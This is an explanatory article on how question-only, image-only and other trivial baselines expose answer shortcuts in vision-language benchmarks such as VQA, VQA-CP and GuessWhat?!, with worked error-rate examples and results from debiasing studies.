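# Question-only and other trivial baselines as tests for shortcuts in vision-language dialogue benchmarks

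## How trivial baselines work and what balance means

A vision-language dialogue benchmark is a collection of images and conversations about them that researchers use to score AI models. For each test item, the model receives an image, the earlier questions and answers (the dialogue history) and a new question. Its score is usually the share of new questions it answers correctly. Benchmark designers hope a high score means the model used both the image and the dialogue history to answer.

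*GuessWhat?!* (de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues, 2016) builds a dialogue benchmark from a guessing game. Two players look at the same photograph. The answerer (called the "oracle" in the paper) knows which object is the target, and the questioner asks yes/no questions to identify it. In one game, the photograph shows cows. After three turns, the questioner knows that the target is a cow, that it is not the big one in the middle, and that it is not on the left. The questioner then asks whether it is on the right, and the correct answer is "yes".

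A model answering the questions should locate the target cow in the photograph and check where it stands. But someone who has never seen the photograph can work out the likely answer by elimination, because if the cow is neither in the middle nor on the left, it is probably on the right. A shortcut is a pattern like this one, which yields correct answers without the ability being tested. This shortcut comes from the dialogue history, but others can come from the wording of a question, the mix of answers across the dataset, or the images themselves.

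Trivial baselines measure how high a score shortcuts can achieve on a benchmark. Most are predictors that lack something the task should require, so their scores show how well a predictor can do without it.

### The baselines

The simplest reference point is the chance level, the expected score from picking uniformly at random among the allowed answers, which is 50% on yes/no questions and 25% with four options. A dominant-class baseline gives every test question the most common answer in the training data. If it scores well, the answers are unbalanced, and every other accuracy on the benchmark is less impressive than it looks. A low score means that no single answer dominates the dataset as a whole, but a model may still be able to guess the answer from an individual question.

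A question-only baseline, or blind model, gets the question and any answer options but no image. Some blind models also get the dialogue history, which would be decisive in the cow example, so a report of their scores should say whether the model had it. A good score suggests a language prior, a regularity that links the wording of a question to its likely answer whatever the image shows. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported both baselines, under the names "prior" and "language-only", for a benchmark of single questions about photographs.

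The same distinction appears in text-only research. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) studied the task of deciding whether one text implies a second. It used ten datasets to test models that read only the second text, and concluded that always guessing the most common answer may be a worse gauge of a task's difficulty than people had thought.

A low question-only score means that this particular blind model found no usable pattern, though a stronger one might. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) also showed that some exploitable patterns appear only in the full input, so no blind model would find them.

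An image-only baseline gets the picture but not the question, and the picture alone can narrow down the likely answers. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) found that a vision-only model could do this on questions about simulated homes by picking out salient colours and basic features of a room. They recommend that researchers test models without language and without vision in separate runs, because either can contain a bias. Designers should hope for a low image-only score, since one picture ought to support many questions with different answers.

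Exactly what the baseline removes matters here too. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, deletes the question but keeps the answer options for multiple-choice items. For yes/no items the model gets only an instruction to reply "yes" or "no", and for open-ended items it gets only the image. A model could therefore score well on the multiple-choice items by using the options alone, without the image.

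Question-only and image-only models are partial-input baselines, which are models deprived of part of the input that the task should need. An oracle-input baseline instead receives ground-truth information, such as an object's true category, that a model would normally have to extract from the image. In GuessWhat?!, a model given the question and the target's true category had a lower error rate than one given the question and the target's pixels (25.7% against 29.2%). Such a gain suggests that imperfect recognition causes some of the model's errors. A near-perfect oracle-input score would suggest that the benchmark requires little beyond the supplied fact. A poor score would suggest that something other than extracting that fact makes the task hard, or that the model cannot use what it receives.

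### The lowest possible error

For any given input there is an error rate that no predictor can beat on average, however large or well trained. Write *a* for an answer, *q* for a question and *v* for an image. P(a) is the probability that *a* is the correct answer to an item drawn at random from the dataset. A predictor that always gives the same answer does best with the commonest one, so its lowest possible error is

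1 − max P(a)

where "max" picks the largest value over all allowed answers. A predictor that reads the question can choose a different answer for each question. Its lowest possible error is

1 − E_q[max P(a|q)]

P(a|q) is the probability that *a* is correct given that the question is *q*, and E_q is the average over questions, each weighted by how often it occurs. The image-only version puts the image where the question was:

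1 − E_v[max P(a|v)]

Here P(a|v) is the probability that *a* is correct given the image *v*, regardless of the question, and E_v averages over images. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) gives the general form, where *x* is the classifier's input. If *x* is the question and the dialogue history, the result is the minimum error for a blind model that reads both.

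Extra input can only lower this minimum or leave it unchanged, because a predictor that reads the question can still ignore it and repeat the most common answer, as the dominant-class predictor does. A question-only minimum far below the dominant-class minimum therefore means that the wording of a question helps a lot in predicting its answer.

In practice nobody knows these probabilities. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) notes that the exact Bayes error is almost always intractable for real-world tasks, because computing it requires full knowledge of the distribution behind the data. Estimating the probabilities from counts can also fail. If every question has its own wording, each *q* occurs once, its single answer has a frequency of 100%, and the formula returns an error of zero. The same happens with images that appear only once. Researchers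 avoid this by grouping questions, for example by their opening words, or by training a question-only model and scoring it on items it has not seen. The model's error approximates the minimum error from above, and a better model gets closer.

It can also fall below the minimum by chance. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), which scores models on data with known probabilities, points out that accuracy on one sampled outcome per input can exceed the best expected accuracy. This is common on small test sets.

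### Overall balance and per-question balance

Suppose a yes/no benchmark has 1,000 questions of two types. Five hundred ask whether some object is present, and "yes" is correct for 400 of them. The other 500 ask whether a person is doing something, and "yes" is correct for 100. The dataset is perfectly balanced overall, with 500 "yes" answers and 500 "no" answers, so a dominant-class baseline gets half the questions wrong.

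Suppose half the questions in a benchmark are about objects and half are about people. A question-only model answers "yes" to every object question and "no" to every person question, and is right 80% of the time on both types, so its error is 20%. A full model that also sees the image has an error of 18%. That is 32 points better than the dominant-class baseline, which has an error of 50%, but the wording of the questions can account for 30 of those points, leaving a gain of only two points from the image. With 1,000 questions, even that gain is uncertain, because chance alone typically moves a 20% error rate by about 1.3 points.

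The dataset lacks per-question balance, meaning that each question's possible answers are about equally common. Goyal and colleagues make this argument about a real dataset they set out to repair. They found that the answer to questions starting with "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, and the answer to those starting with "Is the man standing" was "no" 69% of the time. Making P(a) uniform across the dataset would not remove either pattern, so they targeted P(a|q) by pairing each question with a second, similar image that changes its answer.

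The table compares the toy dataset with a version balanced within each question and with a dataset in which 90% of the answers to every question are "no".

| Dataset | Dominant-class error | Question-only error | Model error | Gain over question-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two question types, 80% and 20% "yes" | 50% | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| Two question types, both 50% "yes" | 50% | 50% | 18% | 32 points |
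| 90% "no" for every question | 10% | 10% | 9% | 1 point |

The lopsided dataset has the lowest model error in the table but the smallest improvement over its trivial baseline. Of its 1,000 questions, 100 have the answer "yes", so a predictor that always answers "no" has 10% error. A model with 9% error makes 90 mistakes. It might find ten of the 100 "yes" cases and raise no false alarms, or it might find 50 and raise 40 false alarms. Reporting accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" items would distinguish these two cases.

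Equal error rates for the dominant-class and question-only baselines do not prove per-question balance. Suppose the answer is "no" 95% of the time for half of the questions and 55% of the time for the other half. The best blind guess is "no" for every question, so both baselines err on 25% of items. A question's wording still carries information about how likely "no" is, but this doesn't affect the error rate because it never changes the best guess.

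Balancing the answers to each question does not rule out shortcuts based on images alone. Both question types could split evenly between "yes" and "no" while the answer is "yes" 80% of the time for some photographs and "no" 80% of the time for the rest. A question-only model could then do no better than 50% error, while an image-only model could reach 20%.

### The share of the possible improvement

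Raw error rates from datasets with different balances are hard to compare. One remedy is to ask how much of the distance between a trivial baseline and human performance a model has covered:

(baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − human error)

A model's score can be rescaled so that 0 means it does no better than the baseline and 1 means it does as well as people. In the part of GuessWhat?! where a player must pick the target after the dialogue ends, the error rate is 82.9% for random guessing, 9.2% for people, and 38.7% for the best neural network in the original paper. The network therefore closes 44.2 of the 73.7 points between random guessing and people, for a rescaled score of 0.60.

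Scaling by what is left to gain is an old idea in statistics. Leo Goodman and William Kruskal derived measures of the proportional reduction in error when predicting categories, according to a memoir of Goodman (National Academy of Sciences, 2024). Their measures use zero error where the formula above uses human error. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) do the same in *Perceptual Score* for models with several kinds of input, dividing by one minus the accuracy of the majority answer, which they call the "maximally possible gain". Using zero error avoids the need to test people, but it assumes that every item has a clear answer.

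The choice of baseline can affect a model's apparent progress more than the model itself does. If human error on the toy dataset is 5%, the model with 18% error has closed 71% of the gap between the dominant-class baseline and human performance (32 of 45 points), but only 13% of the gap between the question-only baseline and human performance (2 of 15). The second figure is the relevant one for a claim about vision.

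The share becomes unstable when the baseline is already close to human performance. In the dataset with 90% "no" answers, the baseline that always answers "no" has 10% error. If human error is 8%, a model with 9% error has covered one of the two points between them, or 50%. If human error were measured again at 7%, the share would be 33%, and at 9% it would be 100%. A human error of 8% measured on 200 questions has a standard error of nearly two points, so all three values are plausible for the same group of people. Wrong labels and ambiguous questions can also raise human error above the baseline's, which makes the denominator negative and the share meaningless. In such cases, the three error rates and the number of test items are more informative than the ratio.

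### Three procedures that share the name "blind"

Researchers have used "blind" to mean training a new model without images, withholding the image from a trained model at test time, or prompting a pretrained model without an image. These tests measure different things, so their scores are not interchangeable.

Training a new model without images approximates the question-only minimum. Goyal and colleagues removed the visual input from an existing model's architecture. Thomason and colleagues kept the entire architecture and replaced the missing input with zero vectors, so that the number of parameters stayed the same. In both cases the model has a full training run to learn whatever the text offers, so its score is mainly evidence about the dataset. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) stresses that this score doesn't establish whether a model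 with access to images relies on the same cues.

Withholding the image from a model trained with images is an attempt to measure how much the model relies on it. If accuracy hardly changes, the model was getting most of its answers from something other than the image. A large drop is harder to interpret. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that, without retraining, the drop may come from the loss of information or from an input unlike anything in training.

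Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* how much unfamiliar input can affect a model's score. They tested LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on 4,500 questions about images, and it scored 88.3%. When they replaced each image with a written description, it scored 72.3%. When they replaced each description with a picture generated from it, the score rose to 84.4%. The image generator had only the description to work from, so the new picture could not add facts about the original image. It still recovered about 12 of the 16 lost points, which suggests that most of the drop came from the absence of a picture rather than from missing information about the original.

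Swapping images between test items, as Gat and colleagues do, keeps the input familiar because every question still comes with a real photograph. But the wrong photograph misleads a model rather than just leaving it uninformed. Suppose a flawless model answers the questions in the dataset with 90% "no" answers, but sees a random other item's image each time. It will say "yes" 10% of the time, regardless of the correct answer, and score 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), below the 90% it would get by always saying "no". Scores also depend on how much of the image is removed. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. The models scored between 50% and 57% with no image, but between 76% and 81% with three quarters of the image area blacked out, so the remaining quarter was enough for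 most of the questions.

Prompting a pretrained model without an image requires no further training and has become the usual check for recent benchmarks. The model may be a pure language model, as in the "Blind LLM" baseline of *SAW-Bench* (2026), or a vision-language model with its image left out. Either way, the score reflects what the model has already learned. *MMGist* (2026) attributes correct text-only answers to questions or options whose phrasing makes only one answer plausible, and to facts about the world that the model already knows. It reports that text-only models were right 66.7% of the time on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams.

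Results without the image can depend on whether the model tested is a vision-language model or a text-only language model. Kim and colleagues compared LLaVA with Vicuna, the language model inside it, on exam-style questions that never had images. Vicuna answered 53.9% correctly and LLaVA 39.8%. So a vision-language model's failure without the image does not show that the text was uninformative. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that open models lost between 34 and 61 points on the basic questions when the image was removed, and takes this as a sign that no sizable part of the benchmark is solvable from text. The Vicuna comparison weakens that inference, because the drop is good evidence that those models needed the image but weaker evidence about what a language model trained on the questions could do. Instructions also affect the score. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan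 and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out.

Training a text-only model on a benchmark's questions can reveal shortcuts that prompting misses, but training a small model can still miss questions that a larger one answers without the image. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) split a benchmark's test questions into parts, trained the text-only model Qwen2-7B on all parts but one, scored it on the part left out, and repeated this until every question had a score. On VSI-Bench, a set of template-made spatial questions about videos, the model scored 24.7 when prompted and 42.7 after training. It had learned, for example, that more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, training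 changed almost nothing (34.2 before, 33.6 after), yet OpenAI's larger GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image or any such training. Brown and colleagues attribute the VSI-Bench result to statistical shortcuts in the questions and the MMMU result mostly to knowledge from pretraining.

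## Visual question answering: balancing answers question by question

Blind baselines became standard in visual question answering (VQA), where a model gets one image and one question, with no dialogue. The best-known dataset, also called VQA, appeared in 2015. It has about 204,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Crowd workers wrote 614,000 questions about them, and each question has ten human answers. A separate part uses 50,000 clipart scenes. Both parts turned out to have strong language priors. Researchers first tried to remove these priors by changing the data, and used question-only models to measure the result. Later, they made question-only models part of the training.

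### Where the priors come from

The workers could see the image while they wrote their questions, and people tend to ask about what they see. The question "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" therefore appears mostly with pictures of clock towers. Researchers call this visual priming bias. According to Goyal and colleagues, answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" scores 87%.

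Priming can also favour "no". Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) found in *Yin and Yang* that always answering "no" scored 98% on the 22 clipart test questions starting with "Are there leaves on". People apparently ask about leaves when a tree has none.

Other priors come from the images. "Tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that start with "How many". Priming may explain why people ask about sport when they see a sports photograph, but tennis is probably such a common answer because of which photographs COCO contains. In the clipart scenes, the answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no" because the clipart library had no rain. VisDial, a later dialogue benchmark, hides the image from the person asking, which guards against priming but can't correct an imbalance in the photographs themselves.

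Zhang and colleagues measured how well such patterns predicted answers to the yes/no clipart questions. Always answering "yes" scored 68.67%. A simple predictor that gave the most common training answer for each four-word opening scored 75.11%, and a neural question-only model scored 78.90%. Their best model with access to the scene scored 79.20%, only 0.3 points higher than the question-only model.

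### Clipart scenes in pairs

Zhang and colleagues then balanced the questions one at a time. They showed workers a scene and a yes/no question, and asked them to flip the answer by changing the scene as little as possible. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. The question still had to make sense in the new scene, so if it asked whether a woman was sitting on a couch, workers could not flip the answer by deleting the woman. Workers could not flip the answer for about 6% of the test scenes, usually because the clipart library lacked the necessary item.

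The question-only model trained on the original data scored 65.98% on the balanced test set, down from 78.90%. This is still well above the 50% chance level, partly because VQA scoring compares a model's answer with ten human answers and gives credit for agreeing with a minority. If six people say "yes" and four say "no", either answer gets full credit. The test set was also not perfectly balanced, since about 20% of its items had no partner with the opposite answer.

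The dominant-class baseline is a better reference point than 50%. Always answering "no" scored 63.85% on the balanced test set, so the blind model's advantage over a constant answer shrank from 10.2 points to 2.1. When Zhang and colleagues also trained the blind model on balanced data, it scored 63.33%, slightly below the constant answer. Their best model with access to the scene scored 74.65% after the same training, so its lead over the blind model grew from 0.3 points to 11.

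Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter score, which counts a pair only if the model answers correctly for both scenes. A blind model receives the same input both times and gives the same answer, but the correct answers are opposite, so it always gets one wrong and scores zero. This holds only because they left out the pairs whose two answers turned out to be the same.

The chance level for this score is 25% rather than zero, because a predictor that tossed a coin separately for each scene would get a quarter of the pairs right. A score above zero shows that a model's answers vary with the scene, but the score must exceed 25% to show that they vary in the right way more often than coin tosses would. The best model got 34.73% after training on balanced data and 9.84% after training on the original data. Another model, which used a general description of the whole scene instead of the objects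 mentioned in the question, got 23.13% even with balanced training.

### VQA v2: finding a second photograph

For the photographic part of VQA, Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph that would change the answer to the same question, because workers cannot easily edit a real photograph to make a standing man sit down. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

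For each original image, the researchers used a neural network trained to recognise objects to find the 24 most similar images in the collection. A worker saw these 24 images with the question and its original answer, and picked one where the question made sense but the answer was different. For example, "What is the woman doing?" would need another picture with a woman in it. Ten new workers then answered the question about the chosen picture, and their most common response became its answer. Choosing among similar images also makes the visual task harder, because a model can't rely on obvious differences between the two pictures.

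The table gives results for the dominant-class baseline, the question-only model, and the best model tested, MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge. The last column is MCB's lead over the question-only model.

| Training data | Test data | Dominant class | Question-only | MCB | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 27.38% | 48.21% | 60.36% | 12.15 points |
| Original | Balanced | 24.04% | 41.40% | 54.22% | 12.82 points |
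| Balanced, half | Balanced | 24.04% | 41.47% | 56.08% | 14.61 points |
| Balanced, all | Balanced | 24.04% | 43.01% | 59.14% | 16.13 points |

With matching training and test data, balancing lowered the question-only model's score by 5.20 points and MCB's by only 1.22, so MCB's lead grew by about four points. Part of this growth comes from the full balanced training set being about twice as large as the original. With a balanced training set of roughly the original size, the lead was 14.61 points. Balance therefore accounts for about 2.5 of the four points, and the extra data for the other 1.5.

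The question-only model still scored 43%, which is 19 points above the dominant-class baseline. One reason is that many questions never got a working pair. Workers found no usable second image for 22% of them. Sometimes the object was too small in the original image to influence the search, so none of the similar images contained it. In other cases the alternative answer was rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow. A question-only model can answer questions of this kind most easily, so the procedure left some of the strongest priors in place. For about 9% of questions, the new answer was the same as the old one, because people disagreed or the worker had picked a poor image. Roughly seven in ten of the original questions therefore have a pair that works as intended.

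Even perfect pairing would not have brought the question-only score down to the dominant-class level. A question-only model gives the same answer for both images and can be right about one of them, so it can score up to 50%, or more with partial credit. That is chance level for a yes/no question but very high for a question with thousands of possible answers. On one of the official test sets, the question-only model scored 67.01% on yes/no questions, compared with 61.20% for always answering "yes". On open questions, whose answers are neither "yes", "no" nor a number, it scored 27.37%, compared with 1.17% for always answering "yes". Most of the remaining benefit of reading the question came from these open questions.

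Models with access to the image also had trouble telling the two images in a pair apart. One model, HieCoAtt, gave the same answer for both images in 59.9% of pairs when trained on the original data and in 49.4% when trained on the balanced data. The share of pairs in which it got both answers right rose from 13.5% with the original data to 17.7% with the balanced data.

### VQA-CP: different answers in training and test

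VQA v2 weakened the priors, but those that remained were the same in the training and test data, so a model could still benefit from learning them. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged the existing questions between the training and test data so that priors learned in training would be misleading at test time. They called the result VQA under Changing Priors (VQA-CP) and made one version from each VQA dataset.

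VQA-CP pools the original training and validation questions and groups those that share both their opening words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" goes into the same group as "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white", but the dog question with the answer "black" goes into a different group. Each group goes entirely into either the training set or the test set. In the first version of VQA-CP, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test set. The procedure also ensures that nearly all the words and answers in the test set appear in training, so that models do not fail merely because a concept is new.

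On the second version, which uses VQA v2 questions, the question-only model scored 15.95%, down 27 points from 43.01% on the ordinary split. MCB lost 23 points, falling from 59.71% to 36.33%, even though it also receives the images. On yes/no questions, MCB scored 41.01%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Agrawal and colleagues concluded that existing models relied heavily on priors, and the figures support this. But MCB still beat the blind model by 20 points, so the figures do not show that it ignored the images. Even an ideal predictor would lose accuracy on VQA-CP. If a photograph is too blurry to show whether a plate is white or cream, the sensible guess is the colour that was more common in training, and VQA-CP is designed to make that guess wrong. Agrawal and colleagues hoped that future models would fall back on priors when visual evidence is weak.

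### Training against a question-only model

By 2018 the question-only model was a routine baseline for new VQA datasets. In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018) trained VQA models against a question-only model. In a typical VQA model of the time, a question encoder converted the question into a list of numbers, which the model combined with information from the image. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attached a small second network that tried to predict the answer from the encoded question alone, which it could do only if the encoding contained a language prior.

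The second network trains to predict answers as well as it can. The main model, including the encoder, trains to minimise

main model's loss − λ × second network's loss

where a loss is a measure of how wrong the predictions are. The encoder thus improves its objective by helping the main model and hurting the question-only network. The constant λ sets how much the second goal counts. If it is too large, the encoder discards even the information that a "What color" question needs a colour as its answer. To counter this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues added a term that rewards the main model for becoming more certain of its answer once it has seen the image.

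*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) uses a question-only network to change how much the main model learns from each example. During training, the network's output raises or lowers the main model's score for each possible answer. For a question about the colour of a banana, the question-only network favours "yellow". If the banana is yellow, the loss on the adjusted scores is small and the main model learns little from the example. If the banana is green, the loss is large and the main model learns more. After training, the researchers use the main model alone.

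Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, applied the approach of Ramakrishnan and colleagues to another model and examined its side effects. The table shows accuracy on the VQA-CP test sets before and after each treatment. "Other" means questions whose answers are not "yes", "no" or a number. The first two rows use VQA-CP v2 and the last uses v1.

| Work | Yes/no | Other | All questions |
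|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | 42.27% → 65.49% | 46.05% → 35.48% | 39.74% → 41.17% |
| Cadene and colleagues | 42.85% → 68.65% | 43.20% → 43.18% | 38.46% → 47.11% |
| Grand and Belinkov | 42.58% → 77.64% | 42.71% → 26.97% | 37.87% → 45.69% |

In all three cases the gain comes mainly from yes/no questions, while accuracy on the open questions stays level or falls. Grand and Belinkov also held out a tenth of the training data, where the usual priors still applied, and accuracy there dropped from 65.79% to 46.94%. Some of the treated model's errors, such as answering "beach" when asked what animal was in a picture, suggest that it had lost useful information from the question.

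### Did the gains come from better use of images?

A model that started using images better should improve on open questions as well as yes/no questions. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, offered another explanation for the pattern in the table. VQA-CP puts each combination of opening words and answer in either the training set or the test set, so answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. A yes/no question has only two possible answers, so avoiding the common training answer is usually enough to get it right.

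To demonstrate this, they built a predictor that uses only the opening words of a question and picks an answer at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions in the VQA-CP test, better than any published method they compared. On open questions, which have too many rare answers to choose from, it scored 0.02%.

Researchers could unintentionally exploit this reversal. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many used the test set to choose their settings, which favours settings that suit the reversed answers. They also tended to check for side effects by retraining the model on VQA v2, where answers are more even and a method that avoids common answers does less damage. Teney and colleagues showed that this check can greatly understate the damage, using a simple method of their own that penalises a model for giving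 the right answer when it sees the wrong image. At the setting with the best overall test score, accuracy fell by 10.5 points on held-out VQA-CP training questions, but by only 2.7 points when the model was retrained on VQA v2.

They recommend evaluating the same trained model on both kinds of data and focusing on the open questions. By that standard, a milder setting of their method showed some progress. It raised accuracy on open test questions from 43.95% to 45.99%, although accuracy on held-out open questions from the training data fell from 55.66% to 53.40%.

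Another group of methods tried to make models focus on the image regions that people considered relevant. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested two of these, HINT and SCR. On VQA-CP, HINT raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%, and SCR raised it to 49.1%. When they replaced the relevant regions with irrelevant ones, the scores were 48.0% and 49.2%. Random regions gave practically the same results. A method with no visual guidance, which pushed the model to give every possible answer a score of zero on 1% of the training examples, reached 48.9%.

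Accuracy on the training set fell in every case, and Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the methods worked by making the model forget the training priors. The image region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions more often with human guidance than with irrelevant or random guidance. But even with human guidance, this was the case for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, and the improvement made no visible difference to accuracy.

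Cadene and colleagues also compared their models' attention with human attention maps. On a scale where random attention scores 0 and agreement between people scores 0.623, their method changed the scores of the three models they tested from 0.431 to 0.443, from 0.191 to 0.210 and from 0.449 to 0.446. These changes are very small compared with a gain of almost nine points on VQA-CP.

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, tested whether the methods helped with shortcuts that occur naturally in VQA v2. They searched its training set for simple rules that predict an answer from words in the question, objects in the image, or both. One rule predicts "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it matched. About 90% of the rules combined words with objects, so a question-only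 model could not have found them.

They then collected the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. For example, one question asks about the sport field in the background of a picture with a racket, and the answer is soccer. UpDown, a widely used model, scored 63.52% on the whole validation set and 33.91% on these counterexamples. Some of that drop may occur because unusual questions are harder. Comparing methods on the same counterexamples avoids this problem. Dancette and colleagues applied seven bias-reduction methods to UpDown, six of which had raised its VQA-CP score by between 4 and 19 points. On the counterexamples, the seven methods changed its score by between -1.66 and +0.50 points.

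Together, these tests suggest that most of the improvement on VQA-CP came from avoiding the training answers, and that better use of images contributed little or nothing. Researchers still kept using the benchmark. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes the two versions of VQA-CP as the main datasets for studying bias in VQA models.

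Language priors also persist in newer models not trained on these splits. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) examined five open vision-language models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 families and found that language priors could override the benefit of relevant visual information. Across 2,839 items, the two Gemma models were less likely to respond correctly when the prior was stronger.

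## GuessWhat?!: what each input is worth in a yes/no guessing game

VQA researchers collected questions first and tried to balance the answers afterwards. De Vries and colleagues hoped the rules of GuessWhat?! would avoid much of the problem from the start. They argued that a questioner who has to find one hidden object will ask about positions and visible properties, which makes the image more useful for answering. They trained a separate answerer on each of the 31 possible combinations of five inputs. Comparing the error rates shows how much of the answerer's success comes from the image and how much from the other inputs.

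### The game and its answers

Each game uses a COCO photograph with 3 to 20 labelled objects, one of which is the randomly chosen target. Besides "yes" and "no", the answerer can reply "not applicable" to questions without a clear answer, such as whether a person is wearing glasses when the photograph doesn't show their face. The questioner sees the list of objects only when ready to guess, and wins by picking the target.

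Crowd workers played 155,280 games and asked 821,889 questions about 66,537 photographs. They won 84.6% of the games, lost 8.4% and left 7.0% unfinished. Of the answers, 52.2% are "no", 45.6% are "yes" and 2.2% are "not applicable". The answers are close to balanced overall, so answering "no" to every question gives an error of 47.8%.

The game also creates some per-question balance without anyone searching for paired images. For the same photograph, the answer to "Is it a person?" is "yes" if the target is a snowboarder and "no" if the target is the snowboard. But the rules don't make the two answers equally common. Their frequency depends on which objects COCO's annotators labelled and what players chose to ask.

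### The answerer model

The answerer model can use up to five inputs, each of which it first converts into a list of numbers:

- the question, which a recurrent network reads word by word
- the whole photograph, which goes through VGG, an image-recognition network
- the crop, which is the smallest rectangle around the target and goes through the same network
- the target's position, as eight numbers for the edges, centre, width and height of that rectangle
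- the target's category, such as "cow", from COCO's labels

The model joins these lists end to end and passes the result through a small neural network, which gives a probability for each of the three answers. De Vries and colleagues trained a new model each time they left out an input. No version receives the dialogue history.

The crop and the position both identify the target, and a human answerer gets that information too. The category is a ground-truth label that a person would have to work out by looking at the object.

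The table gives error rates for the main combinations.

| Inputs | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always "no") | 47.4% | 46.2% | 50.9% |
| Image | 45.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Category | 43.0% | 42.8% | 43.1% |
| Crop | 40.9% | 42.7% | 43.0% |
| Question | 40.2% | 41.7% | 41.2% |
| Question, image | 37.9% | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| Question, position | 28.0% | 31.2% | 31.3% |
| Question, crop | 22.3% | 29.1% | 29.2% |
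| Question, category | 23.1% | 25.8% | 25.7% |
| Question, position, crop | 19.4% | 26.0% | 26.2% |
| Question, category, position | 17.2% | 21.1% | 21.5% |
| Question, category, position, crop | 16.1% | 21.7% | 22.1% |
| Question, category, position, image | 19.2% | 23.2% | 23.5% |

### What the question gives away

The question-only model, which gets no information about the target or the photograph, has a test error of 41.2%, 9.7 points lower than always answering "no". The best model, which gets the question and the target's category and position, has an error 29.4 points lower than that baseline. The question alone therefore yields about a third of the best model's gain.

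De Vries and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from questions about over-represented categories and unlabelled objects. For example, a cloud can never be the target because clouds are not among COCO's 80 categories. If players often ask whether the target is a cloud, a model can learn to answer "no" every time.

The estimate of a third depends on the dominant-class error on the test set, which is oddly high. It is 50.9%, compared with 47.4% on the training set and 46.2% on the validation set. De Vries and colleagues split the photographs at random, so the three sets should have nearly the same mix of answers. The test set has about 10,000 photographs, so chance would typically move its error by only about half a point, even if every question about a photograph had the same answer. But the test error is three points above the error for the whole dataset.

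No other row in their results changes by more than 0.7 points between validation and test. Mazuecos, Luque and colleagues (2021), in *Region under Discussion for visual dialog*, report that 50.5% of test answers are "no", which would make the dominant-class error 49.5%. They used only successful games, which may explain the difference from 50.9%, but the gap between the test set and the other two sets remains unexplained.

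On the validation set, the question-only model is 4.5 points better than always answering "no" and the best model is 25.1 points better, so the question alone yields only 18% of the best model's gain. The image-only model has an error of 46.7% on both sets, which is 4.2 points better than always answering "no" on the test set but half a point worse on the validation set, so it is unclear whether any answers can be predicted from the photographs alone.

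### A target without a question

A model given only the target's category, without the question, has a test error of 43.1% and beats the dominant-class baseline on all three sets. Adding the target's position, its crop and the image, still without the question, lowers the error to 41.8%, close to that of the question-only model.

The order in which people ask questions probably explains this. "Person" is by far the most common word in first questions, so a questioner tends to get an early "yes" when the target is a person. When the target is something less common, such as a toaster, the questioner may get several "no" answers before asking about it. A question-only baseline can't detect this shortcut, because the pattern of answers is related to the target rather than to the wording of the questions.

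Neither shortcut accounts for most of the best model's gain. On the test set, the question alone gains 9.7 points, and the category and position without the question gain 8.8. Together that is 18.5 points, but the model with all three inputs gains 29.4. The other 10.9 points would come from comparing the question with the target, which is the answerer's job. On the validation set, the comparison would account for 16.1 of 25.1 points. These figures are only a rough guide, because gains from separate models need not add up.

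### Why pixels help less than labels

Adding the photograph to the question lowers the test error only from 41.2% to 39.8%. A question and an image are the complete input in VQA, but in GuessWhat?! the answer is also supposed to depend on which object the game picked. A photograph of cows and farmers isn't enough to determine whether "it" is a cow, so a designer should want the gain from adding the image to be small.

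Giving the model information about the target sharply reduces its error, to 31.3% with the position, 29.2% with the crop and 25.7% with the category. The GuessWhat?! paper swaps the last two figures in its text. Its tables are almost certainly right, because the two agree with each other and the text also reports that the category works better.

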